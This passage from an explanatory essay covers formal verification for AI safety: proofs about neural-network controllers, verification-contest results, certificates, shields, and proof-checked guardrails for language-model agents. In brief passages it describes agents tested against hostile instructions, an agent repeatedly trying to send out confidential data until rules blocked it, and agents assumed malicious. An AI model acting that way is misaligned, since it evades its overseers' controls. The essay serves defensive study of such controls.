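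Proving something about the model that wrote the program is far harder. Programs consist of parts with separate jobs, so a prover can state a fact about each part and combine them. For the stream library, the key fact would be that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody has written down what each of them should do. The overall theorem is also unclear, since "gives good answers" is even harder to formalise than "never endangers a person". A proof about one program doesn't cover the next program the model writes, or what the model does when it isn't writing code.

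### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the workshop, the world model would include braking and walking speeds, and the specification would be something like the stopping constraint.

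Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs concern symbols rather than the physical world, and that many serious threats are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require modelling its effects in a human body. The usual reply is that the guarantee was always relative to the world model, and that a cautious model can use ranges and worst cases instead of exact predictions, as engineers already do when they design bridges.

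The reply works well for the robot. If nobody in the workshop moves faster than 1.6 metres per second, a controller that provably meets the last constraint can stop in time, and proving this doesn't require a theory of why people walk. The reply works less well for the DNA sequence, because nobody knows which worst case to put in the model. A model broad enough to cover every case might rule out every sequence, which would be safe but useless. The proposal therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks in surroundings that engineers understand or can control.

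By late 2026 the verifier had advanced much further than the other two components, at least for ordinary software. According to Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, the Beneficial AI Foundation of Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has joined it and Signal in a project to verify Signal's protocol and code. The "world" in these proofs consists of a processor and an operating system, which people designed and documented. There is no comparable model of a hospital or a city. Lim and colleagues conclude from their work on software that the bottleneck is no longer proving properties but deciding which ones to prove. This applies even more to AI systems that act among people.

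### A claimed limit on every verifier

A theorem from April 2026 seems to threaten all such plans. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) concludes that no fixed formal system, whatever its computing power, can certify all compliant behaviour.

Hasan encodes one episode of behaviour as a bit string x containing an input, the system's output and a policy. P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy on that input. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It is low for a million zeros and almost certainly high for a million coin flips.

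The theorem concerns a sound formal system T that can express statements about P(x) and K(x) and whose proofs a program can list. It also assumes that compliant strings are common, a condition Hasan calls richness. This means that for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ of the 2ᵐ strings of length m are compliant. Fewer than 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ strings have complexity below m − d, so at least one compliant string of each such length has complexity at least m − d.

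The theorem states that, for all sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". Suppose it could for arbitrarily large n. Then a program could search T's proofs for such a statement and print the x in it. This program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log n bits to write, so for large n the program is shorter than n bits. But T is sound, so K(x) is greater than n, and no program that short can print x. This contradiction proves the theorem. The argument closely follows one that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

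Hasan infers from this that T cannot certify all compliant episodes above a given complexity. The inference fails because certifying an episode requires a proof of P(x) alone, and the theorem rules out only a proof of both P(x) and K(x) > n. T may be able to prove that an episode complies without being able to prove that it is complex.

The robot is a counterexample. Suppose the input is a distance with a million random digits, the output is a speed, and the policy is that the speed must not exceed 1.2. Comparing two numbers settles whether the episode complies, and any formal system that can do basic arithmetic can write out that comparison as a proof for each compliant episode, however complex. Under an even simpler policy that permits everything, every episode provably complies. The theorem still applies, so the obstacle must come entirely from the statement about complexity.

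Incompleteness does matter when no finite check can decide compliance. Suppose the output is itself a program, and the policy is that it must never delete a certain file, however long it runs. Turing's work on whether programs halt implies that no sound system of this kind can prove every true statement of the form "this program never deletes the file". This limit was known long before Hasan's theorem and doesn't depend on Kolmogorov complexity.

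Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output. This saves the recipient from searching for one, but it wouldn't avoid the supposed limit. By Hasan's definition, T certifies an episode if there is a proof which T's checker accepts. If some compliant episodes had no such proof, there would be none to attach to their outputs.

Saying that a network obeys a constraint on every input is a stronger claim than saying it complied in one episode. If there are finitely many inputs, checking them all would in principle show whether the claim is true, but for most networks no computer could finish.

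## Proving that a trained network obeys a constraint

Instead of trying every input, a verification tool reasons about whole ranges of inputs at once. The first workshop controller is small enough to show how this works on paper. It sets the speed to

v = 0.5·ReLU(d − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(d − 3)

and the constraint is that v never exceeds 1.2 while the distance d is between 0 and 5 metres.

### A proof by cases

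The simplest method starts with the range of the input and calculates a range for each step of the network in turn. If d is between 0 and 5, then d − 1 is between −1 and 4, so the first unit's output is between 0 and 4. Similarly, the second unit's output is between 0 and 2. The speed v would be highest if the first unit were at its maximum and the second at its minimum, so v is at most 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 2.

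This *interval bound* of 2 is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the controller's speed stays below 1.2. It is loose because it combines values that never occur together. The first unit returns 4 only at 5 metres, and the second returns 0 only at 3 metres or less.

Splitting the range at d = 3, where the second unit switches on, solves the problem:

- Up to 3 metres, the second unit returns 0 and the first returns at most 2, so v is at most 1.
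- Beyond 3 metres, both units are on and simply return their inputs, so v = 0.5(d − 1) − 0.5(d − 3) = 1.

The speed therefore never exceeds 1, and the constraint holds. Keeping d as a symbol matters beyond 3 metres. Ranges alone would put the first unit between 2 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2. This again gives a bound of 2 on the speed, because ranges leave out the fact that the two units rise together.

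Splitting the faulty controller's range at 4 metres, where its second unit switches on, leads straight to its counterexample.

### A proof by brute force

An engineer might instead use a computer to calculate the good controller's speed at 5,001 distances, one millimetre apart. The highest result is 1. The speed cannot change much between these distances, because each of its two terms changes by at most 0.5 metres per second for each metre of distance, and together they change by at most 1 metre per second. Every distance is within half a millimetre of one of the 5,001, so v is at most 1 + 0.0005 = 1.0005 everywhere.

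One fact about the slope makes the table of tests a proof. The grid is finer than necessary. Thirteen distances 0.4 metres apart would be enough, because every distance would then be within 0.2 metres of a tested one, and 1 + 0.2 is still within the limit. But the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs. A network with five inputs, each tested at 5,001 values, would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations.

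Both proofs are valid, but only the proof by cases shows that the controller levels off, because it contains the cancellation that keeps the speed at 1 beyond 3 metres. Someone who read all 5,001 speeds would notice that they stop rising, but the brute-force proof uses only their maximum and doesn't explain why they stop.

### Bounding and branching

Verification tools automate and extend the proof by cases. As Isac, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), a tool usually writes the network as a set of equations and adds the opposite of what it is meant to prove. If a and b are the outputs of the robot's two units, the problem becomes:

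- v = 0.5a − 0.5b
- a = ReLU(d − 1) and b = ReLU(d − 3)
- 0 ≤ d ≤ 5
- v > 1.2

Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the constraint holds. Without the two ReLU equations, the system would be linear, and linear programming, a standard technique for linear equations and inequalities, would quickly find a solution or show that none exists. A tool can make a ReLU linear by splitting on whether the unit is on or off, as in the proof by cases. It can also *relax* the ReLU by replacing it with straight-line bounds that hold over the whole range.

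The graph of a never rises above the straight line from 0 at d = 0 to 4 at d = 5, so a ≤ 0.8d. Similarly, b never falls below the line s(d − 3), for any slope s between 0 and 1. Together these give

v ≤ 0.4d − 0.5s(d − 3)

How tight this bound is depends on s. A slope of 0 shows only that v is at most 2, and a slope of 1 that it is at most 1.5. With s = 0.8, the terms in d cancel and v is at most 1.2, which proves the constraint without splitting but leaves no margin. If the limit were 1.1, the tool would still have to split.

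Most leading tools carry straight-line bounds like these through the network layer by layer. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification contest, automatically adjusts its bounds to make them as tight as possible (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). If the result is still inconclusive, the tool uses *branch and bound*. It picks a unit that could be on or off and calculates new bounds for each case. It then drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again, until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

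### Why the problem is hard

A network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of units that are on and off. For 300 units, which is small by current standards, that is about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good bounds rule out most of them in practice, but ReLU networks can encode difficult logical puzzles, which suggests that no method can always avoid this growth.

One such puzzle is called 3-SAT. It consists of a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to set each variable to yes or no so that every clause is true. To turn it into a network, let each variable be an input between 0 (no) and 1 (yes), and use two kinds of building block:

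- x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it detects inputs that are neither yes nor no.
- ReLU(z − x − y) is 1 if "x or y or not z" is false, and 0 for every other combination of yes and no.

If the network adds up one block for each variable and one for each clause, its output is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Proving that the output is always above zero is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

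3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a fast method for solving every 3-SAT puzzle would also give fast methods for many other problems, from scheduling to circuit design. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't. Isac and colleagues note that searching for a counterexample is also NP-complete, even if the network uses only ReLU units and the constraint consists only of upper and lower limits.

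NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are manageable. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks in much the same way, and four tools solved all of them.

### What current tools can prove

The main track of the 2026 contest contained 3,373 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on six groups of problems.

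| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

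The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. When researchers first verified them, a single problem took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on how much the input may vary and how the network was trained. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel. One group of 60 problems used networks trained to be easier to verify, but its designer deliberately included many hard cases, and α,β-CROWN solved only 38. Since designers often remove easy problems as well, an engineer cannot use the solve rates to estimate how likely a tool is to succeed on a new network.

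Most of the image problems also involve a much narrower constraint than the robot's speed limit. The classification of one photograph must stay the same if each pixel changes by a small amount. A proof covers every such change, far more than anyone could test, but it does not cover other photographs. The constraints on the drone controller and ACAS Xu are closer to the robot's because they cover whole regions of possible situations.

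Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. They multiply calculated values together as well as switching units on and off, so splitting into cases does not leave a linear problem. The contest's two vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 constraints on them, each allowing every pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its full range. A large language model has at least ten thousand times as many parameters, so these methods are far from being able to verify one. Some researchers instead base proofs about small transformers on how the network works internally, but this approach has its own difficulties.

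### Why a "yes" needs a certificate

When a tool reports that a network violates a constraint, it can supply a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A report that the constraint holds usually comes with nothing to check. So when tools in the contest disagree, the organisers accept that the constraint holds unless the tool claiming a violation produces a valid counterexample.

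The tool ACT reported that the constraint held in all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove, which gave it the top score for that group. All 200 answers may be right, but the designers had removed most problems with a known counterexample, and they warn that the group may not expose unsound tools. ACT lost points for ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the contest. Without certificates, outsiders can't tell whether the 77 extra answers come from difficult proofs or a bug.

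The tool Vibecheck came second. Its developers "vibe-coded" it over two months, mostly by having Anthropic's Claude write the program. It solved 3,108 problems with no penalties, but checking its proofs would still be better than relying on that record or reading its code.

Rounding is another source of error. Computers store most numbers to a fixed precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In the common 16-digit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Rounding could undermine the relaxation that bounded the robot's speed at exactly 1.2, because the tool might compute a bound slightly above or below the true one. The proof by cases has a margin of 0.2, so tiny errors would not affect its conclusion.

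To allow for rounding, earlier editions of the contest accepted counterexamples that only just failed to break the constraint. In principle, one tool could prove a constraint and another could refute it, and both would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the constraint without that allowance.

### Certificates made of multipliers

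Isac and colleagues developed what they believed to be the first method for making a verification tool produce certificates when it finds no counterexample. It uses Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. If a set of them has no solution, one can always multiply each by a suitable number and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. These multipliers are the certificate.

The robot's relaxed problem shows how this works. It contains the inequalities a ≤ 0.8d, b ≥ d − 3 and b ≥ 0. A tool could supply the multipliers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Applying them and adding the results gives

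0.5a − 0.5b ≤ 0.4d − 0.4(d − 3) = 1.2

The left side is v, so v cannot be greater than 1.2, but a counterexample would need it to be. Finding the multipliers may have taken a long search, but checking them takes a few lines of arithmetic. The checker also has to confirm that the straight-line bounds are valid for the ReLU units.

When the tool has split the problem, the certificate is a tree. Each branching point records which unit the tool split on, and each end point holds the multipliers for one case. The checker confirms that every split covers both possibilities and that every case ends in a contradiction. The tree may also contain lemmas, which are facts the tool derived along the way. For example, in the robot's case beyond 3 metres, d − 1 is at least 2, so the first unit must be on and needs no split.

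Isac and colleagues added this method to Marabou, an established verification tool, and tested it on ACAS Xu. The modified tool produced certificates in almost all cases and took 5.7% longer on average. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the original problem.

### Who checks the checker

Marabou's checker had some of the weaknesses that the certificates were supposed to overcome. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that it was part of Marabou, was written in C++, and also used rounded arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving things about them. The replacement uses exact arithmetic, which is slow, so it offers several modes that trade reliability against speed.

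In the 2023 paper, the proof that the new checker is correct was still work in progress. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) reports that the team has since finished it and calls the result the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Komendantskaya argues that certificates are also useful because a proof about a network is often only one part of a larger proof. For a self-driving car that must keep its distance, one would prove that the network's outputs meet some condition, that they still meet it after conversion into real units, and that the car then never hits the one in front. Different programs are good at different parts of this work, and a certificate lets one program use another's result without having to trust that program.

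Exact checking doesn't remove every problem with rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that tools usually prove things about an ideal network that calculates with full precision, while the network on the device rounds its numbers and may add them in a different order. Such proofs therefore rely on the earlier assumption that the code that runs is the code that was proved. General software verifiers can analyse the device's actual code, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that they are not yet good at it. Given 15 minutes for each of 912 problems, they mostly reached no conclusion, and 3% of their verdicts were wrong. It may be more practical to prove a stricter limit than the requirement, such as 1.19 instead of 1.2, provided that engineers can show the rounding errors stay smaller than the difference.

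### The size of the proofs

Checking one set of multipliers is quick. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time grows only in proportion to the size of the inequalities and the numbers in them. But a tree may have an enormous number of end points. Unless an unexpected result in complexity theory is true, some constraints that hold have no short proof in any system whose proofs are quick to check.

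Tools also make their proofs longer than necessary, because they record each lemma when they find it, before it is clear whether the proof will need it. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace backwards from each contradiction to the lemmas it depends on and delete the others. They then look for smaller sets of lemmas that are still enough to derive the contradiction. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the problems, and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

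Another idea is to verify a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a certificate in two parts. One proves that a simplified network obeys the constraint. The other proves that the simplified network allows for everything the original could do, so the original must obey it too. The expected benefit is much shorter proofs, but the paper presents the method as work in progress.

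Certificates are not yet standard practice. VNN-COMP doesn't require them, although Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal. The strongest tools are also the hardest to adapt to produce certificates, because their speed depends on graphics processors and rounded arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) suggests running such solvers unchanged and exporting their multipliers as exact fractions for a separate checker. *TorchLean* (2026) formalises neural networks inside the proof assistant Lean, but in February 2026 its developers were still working on a full version of α,β-CROWN's method in Lean. For now, an engineer often has to choose between the tool that proves the most and one that produces certificates.

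### Why a penalty guarantees nothing

One can try to make a network obey the constraint during training instead of verifying it afterwards. A common method adds a penalty for violations to the quantity that training minimises. This usually reduces violations, but it can't guarantee that there are none.

One reason is that the penalty covers only the training examples. If those examples were the robot's five test distances, the faulty controller would have a penalty of zero and still break the limit. Another is that training balances the penalty against accuracy, so the trained network may still violate the constraint in a few cases if that gives a better fit.

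*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) measured how often networks trained to obey a constraint break it on inputs near the data. One network predicted five kinds of household spending, under the rules that total spending must be below income and that going out must take less than 5% of income. After training with a penalty for breaking these rules, it obeyed them for 93.5% of the households in the test. But for 97% of all households in the data, a verification tool found a counterexample that changed no input by more than a tenth of its range. On a loan-approval task, similar networks obeyed the rule in every test, but the tool still found a few nearby counterexamples.

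### Constraints guaranteed by training

The same researchers had already guaranteed constraints for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results. *SaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2021) uses a solver that must satisfy every hard condition and satisfies as many soft ones as possible. It treats the constraint as a hard condition and fitting the training examples as soft conditions.

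A hard condition can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose the robot had a linear controller, v = wd + c. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so v ≤ 1.2 holds for every d from 0 to 5 exactly when c ≤ 1.2 and 5w + c ≤ 1.2. The solver only has to choose weights that satisfy these two inequalities. In general the reasoning is more complicated, and the solver became too slow with more than a few dozen examples. SaDe therefore takes small steps, each using a few examples and searching only near the current weights, roughly in the direction ordinary training would take.

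This doesn't work directly for a neural network, whose output depends on its weights in a much more complicated way. DeepSaDe uses the solver only for the last layer and trains the earlier layers in the ordinary way. Interval bounds, like those in the robot example, give the range of values that can reach the last layer, and the solver chooses weights for that layer that satisfy the constraint over the whole range. Changing the earlier layers also changes the range, which can break the guarantee, so the method saves only versions of the network from just before such a change.

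The guarantee can reduce performance. The table compares DeepSaDe with the best result from ordinary or penalty-based training. For the digit and sushi tasks, the percentages show how often the whole answer was right.

| Task and rule | Result with guarantee | Result without | Training time with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending: total below income, limit on going out | Error of 38.4 | Error of 30.5 | 28 hours, 4 minutes |
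| Loans: refuse low earners with no credit history | 80.0% right | 80.2% right | 7 minutes, 45 seconds |
| Music genre: Beatles songs must be rock or pop | 80.1% right | 82.5% right | 1.8 hours, 2 minutes |
| Four handwritten digits: sum must exceed 10 | 6.6% right | 23.9% right | 63 hours, 54 minutes |
| Ranking four kinds of sushi: order must be consistent | 11.1% right | 4.1% right | 5 hours, 5 minutes |

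The guarantee made no statistically significant difference to performance on loans and music, though it took more time. It ruined the network's performance on the digits. It helped on the sushi, because when a penalty was strong enough to enforce a consistent order, training did little to favour the right one. All these networks are small. DeepSaDe doesn't supply certificates, so the guarantee depends on the solver being correct.

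### Output layers that enforce a rule

A simpler way to guarantee a constraint is to build it into the last step of the calculation. For the robot, that step could replace any speed above 1.2 with 1.2. The proof that the commanded speed never exceeds 1.2 then takes one line and holds whatever the rest of the network does, so the network can be any size.

Similar steps exist for other rules. A music classifier can choose the highest-scoring genre that the rule allows. Goyal and colleagues tried this with linear models and found no counterexamples and no loss of accuracy compared with penalties. This approach is less suitable when there are many ways to correct an answer. If predicted spending exceeds income, for example, the rule doesn't determine which expense to reduce. MultiplexNet, a more general output layer, takes a rule written as a list of alternatives and ensures that the output satisfies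 one of them. But Goyal and colleagues point out that the list can become exponentially long, and that the layer cannot enforce rules that depend on the input, such as "if someone is near, stop". A separate program called a shield can check such conditions before the system acts.

An output layer that enforces the limit can also make an explanation true. With this layer, the faulty controller would drive at exactly 1.2 wherever it now breaks the limit, and it would be accurate to say that it goes no faster because of the limit.

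## Checking each action before it is taken

A shield between the network and the wheels can enforce a rule such as "if someone is near, stop". It checks each action the network proposes against the current situation before the action reaches the wheels. Engineers then need to prove things only about the shield and its rule, and the network can keep learning.

### Shields

A shield checks each action a system proposes and, if the action fails the check, substitutes a safe one. Researchers use shields in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. Trial and error near people is dangerous, so a shield is useful during training as well as afterwards.

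The earlier constraint on stopping distance can serve as the check. Its general form for a person who stands still is

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

where d is the distance to the person, t is the time before the robot can start to brake, a is its deceleration, and v is the highest speed it would reach during t. Suppose that the shield checks ten times a second and the brakes respond immediately, so t is 0.1 seconds. The robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and the person is 0.5 metres away.

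- At 0.9 metres per second, the robot needs 0.09 + 0.405 = 0.495 metres, so the proposal passes.
- At 1.0 metres per second, it needs 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 metres, so the shield blocks the proposal and brakes instead.

The shield must check that the robot will still be able to stop in time after the action, not just that it won't hit anyone before the next check. At 1.0 metres per second, the robot would cover 10 centimetres before the next check and still be 40 centimetres from the person. But it would then need 50 centimetres to stop, so it would hit the person whatever it did next. A shield that checked only one step ahead would allow that speed and then have no safe action left to substitute.

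### Proving that a safe action remains

The designers therefore have to prove that the shield never runs out of safe actions. For the robot, this means proving that it can always still stop in time, or v²/(2a) ≤ d. The proof has three parts:

1. The condition holds at the start, when the robot is standing still.
2. Any proposal that passes the check preserves it. The robot covers at most v·t before the next check, which leaves at least d − v·t, and the check ensures that this is no less than v²/(2a).
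3. Braking preserves it too, because the distance to the person and the distance the robot needs to stop shrink by the same amount.

The condition therefore holds after every step. Computer scientists call such a condition an *invariant*. For example, after a tenth of a second at 0.9 metres per second, the robot has 41 centimetres left and needs 40.5.

This proof holds however the network chooses its speeds, but only if the person stands still. If the person might walk towards the robot, the shield would need the earlier, longer formula, which makes an exception for a robot that has already stopped.

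### Continuous motion

A shield makes decisions at intervals, but a robot moves continuously and could hit someone between two checks. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes how to include this motion in the proof. The model is a loop in which the controller chooses an action, the surroundings respond, possibly in the worst way, and differential equations then describe the motion until the next decision. In the robot's equations, the distance to the person falls at the rate v, and braking reduces v at the rate a.

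The model contains a *control envelope* in place of the network, because including the network would typically make a proof for unlimited time infeasible. The envelope lists the permitted actions for each kind of situation. The robot's envelope permits braking and any speed that passes the stopping check. A proof about the envelope applies to every controller that takes only permitted actions.

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for such models, can prove statements of this form:

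v²/(2a) ≤ d → [robot] d ≥ 0

In words, if the robot can stop in time at the start, no run of the system, however long, takes it past the person. Other tools calculate which positions a system can reach within a limited time. According to Mitsch, their approximations restrict the guarantees to a few seconds in practice, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

The proof applies to the real robot only if the real robot behaves like the model. A method called ModelPlex turns the model into a monitor that checks this while the system runs. The monitor only does arithmetic on current measurements, because the difficult reasoning was done in advance. Suppose the robot starts 0.5 metres from a person and drives at 0.9 metres per second for a tenth of a second. According to the model, it should still be at least 0.41 metres away. If the sensor measures 0.35 metres, something the model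 excludes has happened, such as the person stepping forward, and the monitor switches to a safe fallback.

The robot would brake at once, but it needs 0.405 metres to stop and has only 0.35, so the guarantee still doesn't hold even though the monitor has detected a false assumption.

Mitsch points out that shields also limit how good a learner can become, because they confine it to actions that engineers have already verified, and that frequent interference is undesirable. One remedy is to make the safety margin part of the reward. The robot's margin is d − v·t − v²/(2a), which is 0.005 metres at a speed of 0.9 and −0.1 at 1.0. The learner then gets a penalty for choosing 1.0 even if no collision occurs. After training, a verification tool can try to prove that the network always stays within the envelope. Any counterexamples show where the network still needs the shield. Mitsch sketches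 this combination, and tools for many of its parts exist.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

The robot's designers worked out the safe actions themselves. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) considers a case where someone else can do this work. A computer receives a program from a stranger and has to determine whether it is safe to run. Under Necula's scheme, the stranger must supply the program with a proof of its safety.

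The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for using them. The stranger then calculates the program's verification condition for this policy and proves it. The owner's computer recalculates the condition to confirm that the proof concerns this program and this policy, and then checks the proof. After that, the program can run any number of times without further checks. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, the check will usually fail, but if it succeeds, the program that arrived still obeys the policy.

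Necula's main example is a function in hand-optimised machine code that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires the function to read only memory it is permitted to access, and to return a whole number if it receives a valid list. The proof relies on the invariant that each time the program's loop begins, one storage location holds a valid list and another holds a whole number. The proof does not establish that the returned number is the sum, and a function that always returned zero could satisfy the same policy.

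One proof can cover every run of Necula's function because the whole program exists before it runs. A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email or payment services. It usually chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last, so there is no complete program to prove anything about. Several designs from 2026 therefore check each action separately.

### Executable proof-constrained actions

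*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a design in which the agent submits an action in a fixed format, such as a transfer with an amount. Software that uses no AI translates the action into a formula. The system combines this formula with the current state and the safety rules, then passes the result to Z3, which works like a SAT solver but can also handle numbers. The system allows the action if Z3 finds values that make the combined formula true ("satisfiable") and blocks it if no such values exist ("unsatisfiable").

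Wu and colleagues build the formula from the action itself because they worry that a model could supply a proof that doesn't match what it then does. Despite its name, the system therefore doesn't rely on any proof from the agent.

One of Wu and colleagues' scenarios has a daily transfer limit of 500. Suppose the agent has already sent 450 and asks to send another 100. The new total of 550 would contradict the rule, so the system blocks the transfer. A filter that looked at each payment separately would let it through. Wu and colleagues prove that the system always stays in states that the rules permit. They assume that the formula matches what the action does, that the agent can't alter the rules or the recorded state, and that every action goes through the check.

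This guarantee also depends on what "satisfiable" means. Suppose the bank charges a fee of between 0 and 20, which it reveals only afterwards. The agent has sent 450 and wants to send 40. Z3 has to satisfy

total = 450 + 40 + fee, 0 ≤ fee ≤ 20, total ≤ 500

It returns "satisfiable", because a fee of 5 gives a total of 495, even though a fee of 20 would give 510. The result shows that at least one possible outcome is within the rules, so it guarantees that the action will stay within them only if the state and the action allow just one outcome. Wu and colleagues assume that each action leads from a known state to exactly one next state, so this problem doesn't arise in their examples, but it would in any application where facts such as the fee were left open.

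The solution, as in network verification, is to give Z3 the rule's negation, total > 500, and allow the action only if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable". For the transfer of 40, Z3 could then return a fee of 20 as a counterexample.

In the transfer scenario, the check was right for every sequence of actions from five language models. A sixth model produced no valid runs. When a language model judged the same kinds of sequence instead, it was right between 43% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Z3 took 0.44 milliseconds on average and the judge about 15 seconds, but Z3's time covers only the solver's own calculation. In another scenario, one agent ran for twelve rounds. After it read confidential data, the rules blocked its access to the public internet, and it eventually stopped trying to send the data out. Wu and colleagues present these experiments as illustrations of the mechanism,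 and there are too few experiments to show how it would perform in general use.

### Certificates in Hoare logic

Hoare logic is a standard method for reasoning about programs. It describes an action by a *precondition*, which must hold before the action, and a *postcondition*, which must hold after it. For deleting a file, the precondition might be that the file is in the agent's own folder and is more than 30 days old, and the postcondition might be that the file is gone and all others remain. A proof in Hoare logic shows that if the precondition holds, the action makes the postcondition true. Such proofs can be combined into a proof about a sequence of actions if each action's postcondition implies the next action's precondition.

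*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses these conditions to control an agent's tools. The agent proposes an action and its details, such as which file to delete, but supplies no proof. The system checks the precondition, carries out the action, checks the postcondition and produces a certificate in Lean. The certificates for a series of actions form a chain, in which the state after each action must be the state before the next. A valid chain guarantees that every action in it met its stated conditions. The system checks the postcondition only after acting, so this check can detect a wrongly deleted file but can't restore it, and preventing harm depends on the preconditions.

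Koomullil tested the preconditions with an agent based on GPT-5 that managed files in an isolated folder. The original plan was to mislead the agent with hostile instructions, but the agent ignored them more than 95% of the time. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs, so the experiment tested the check rather than the agent's judgement.

| Check | Unsafe actions blocked | Harmless deletions and similar actions blocked |
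|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| List of forbidden patterns | 5 of 18 | 0 of 6 |
| Preconditions | 12 of 18 | 0 of 6 |

The preconditions missed Koomullil's target of blocking 95%. Five of the six actions that got through were deletions within a limit of five, and the system blocked the sixth deletion. The other was a move of a recently changed file, and the preconditions set no age limit for moves. The system applied its conditions correctly each time, but they permitted actions Koomullil had counted as unsafe. The theorem about the certificates therefore remains true, and the low score measures how well the conditions captured what Koomullil wanted. The score is also a rough estimate because it is based on only 18 actions.

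### Proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) stays closest to Necula's idea, because the agent has to prove that each action is acceptable. In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract sets a budget of 2,000 euros including fees, allows only hotels rated at least 7, and permits only the consulate to receive the passport.

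The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all access to the contract's tools. For each action, the agent submits the request with a proof written in Lean. The Airlock itself works out the statement that the agent must prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. If C means that a state obeys the contract and D(s, s′) means that the action could lead from state s to state s′, the statement is roughly:

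for every s that fits what the agent can see and obeys C, there is an s′ with D(s, s′), and every such s′ obeys C

The words "every s" cover facts the agent doesn't know, and "every such s′" covers results nobody can predict. If the agent has committed 900 euros and a hotel may charge up to 1,000, the agent can prove that the total will stay within 2,000 whatever the hotel charges. If the hotel may charge up to 1,200, the statement is false and has no proof, even though the actual bill might be lower. A bare "satisfiable" would not be enough in such cases.

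Without the requirement that at least one s′ exists, the agent could give an empty proof of the statement, like the one about 3ˣ = 5, for any action that the model excluded altogether.

Prices and bookings may change while the agent looks for a proof, so at intervals the Airlock runs a control step that serves the same purpose as the robot's brakes. If waiting is safe, the Airlock waits. Otherwise it corrects the problem, or ends the contract and refunds the family's deposit. The agent's proof must also allow for a stated number of these steps between the agent's last observation and its action.

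Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints then hold at every instant until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The proof checker is sound.
2. The models of the tools include everything that can happen while a tool is in use.
3. The control step starts the contract only in a state that obeys it, and keeps it that way.
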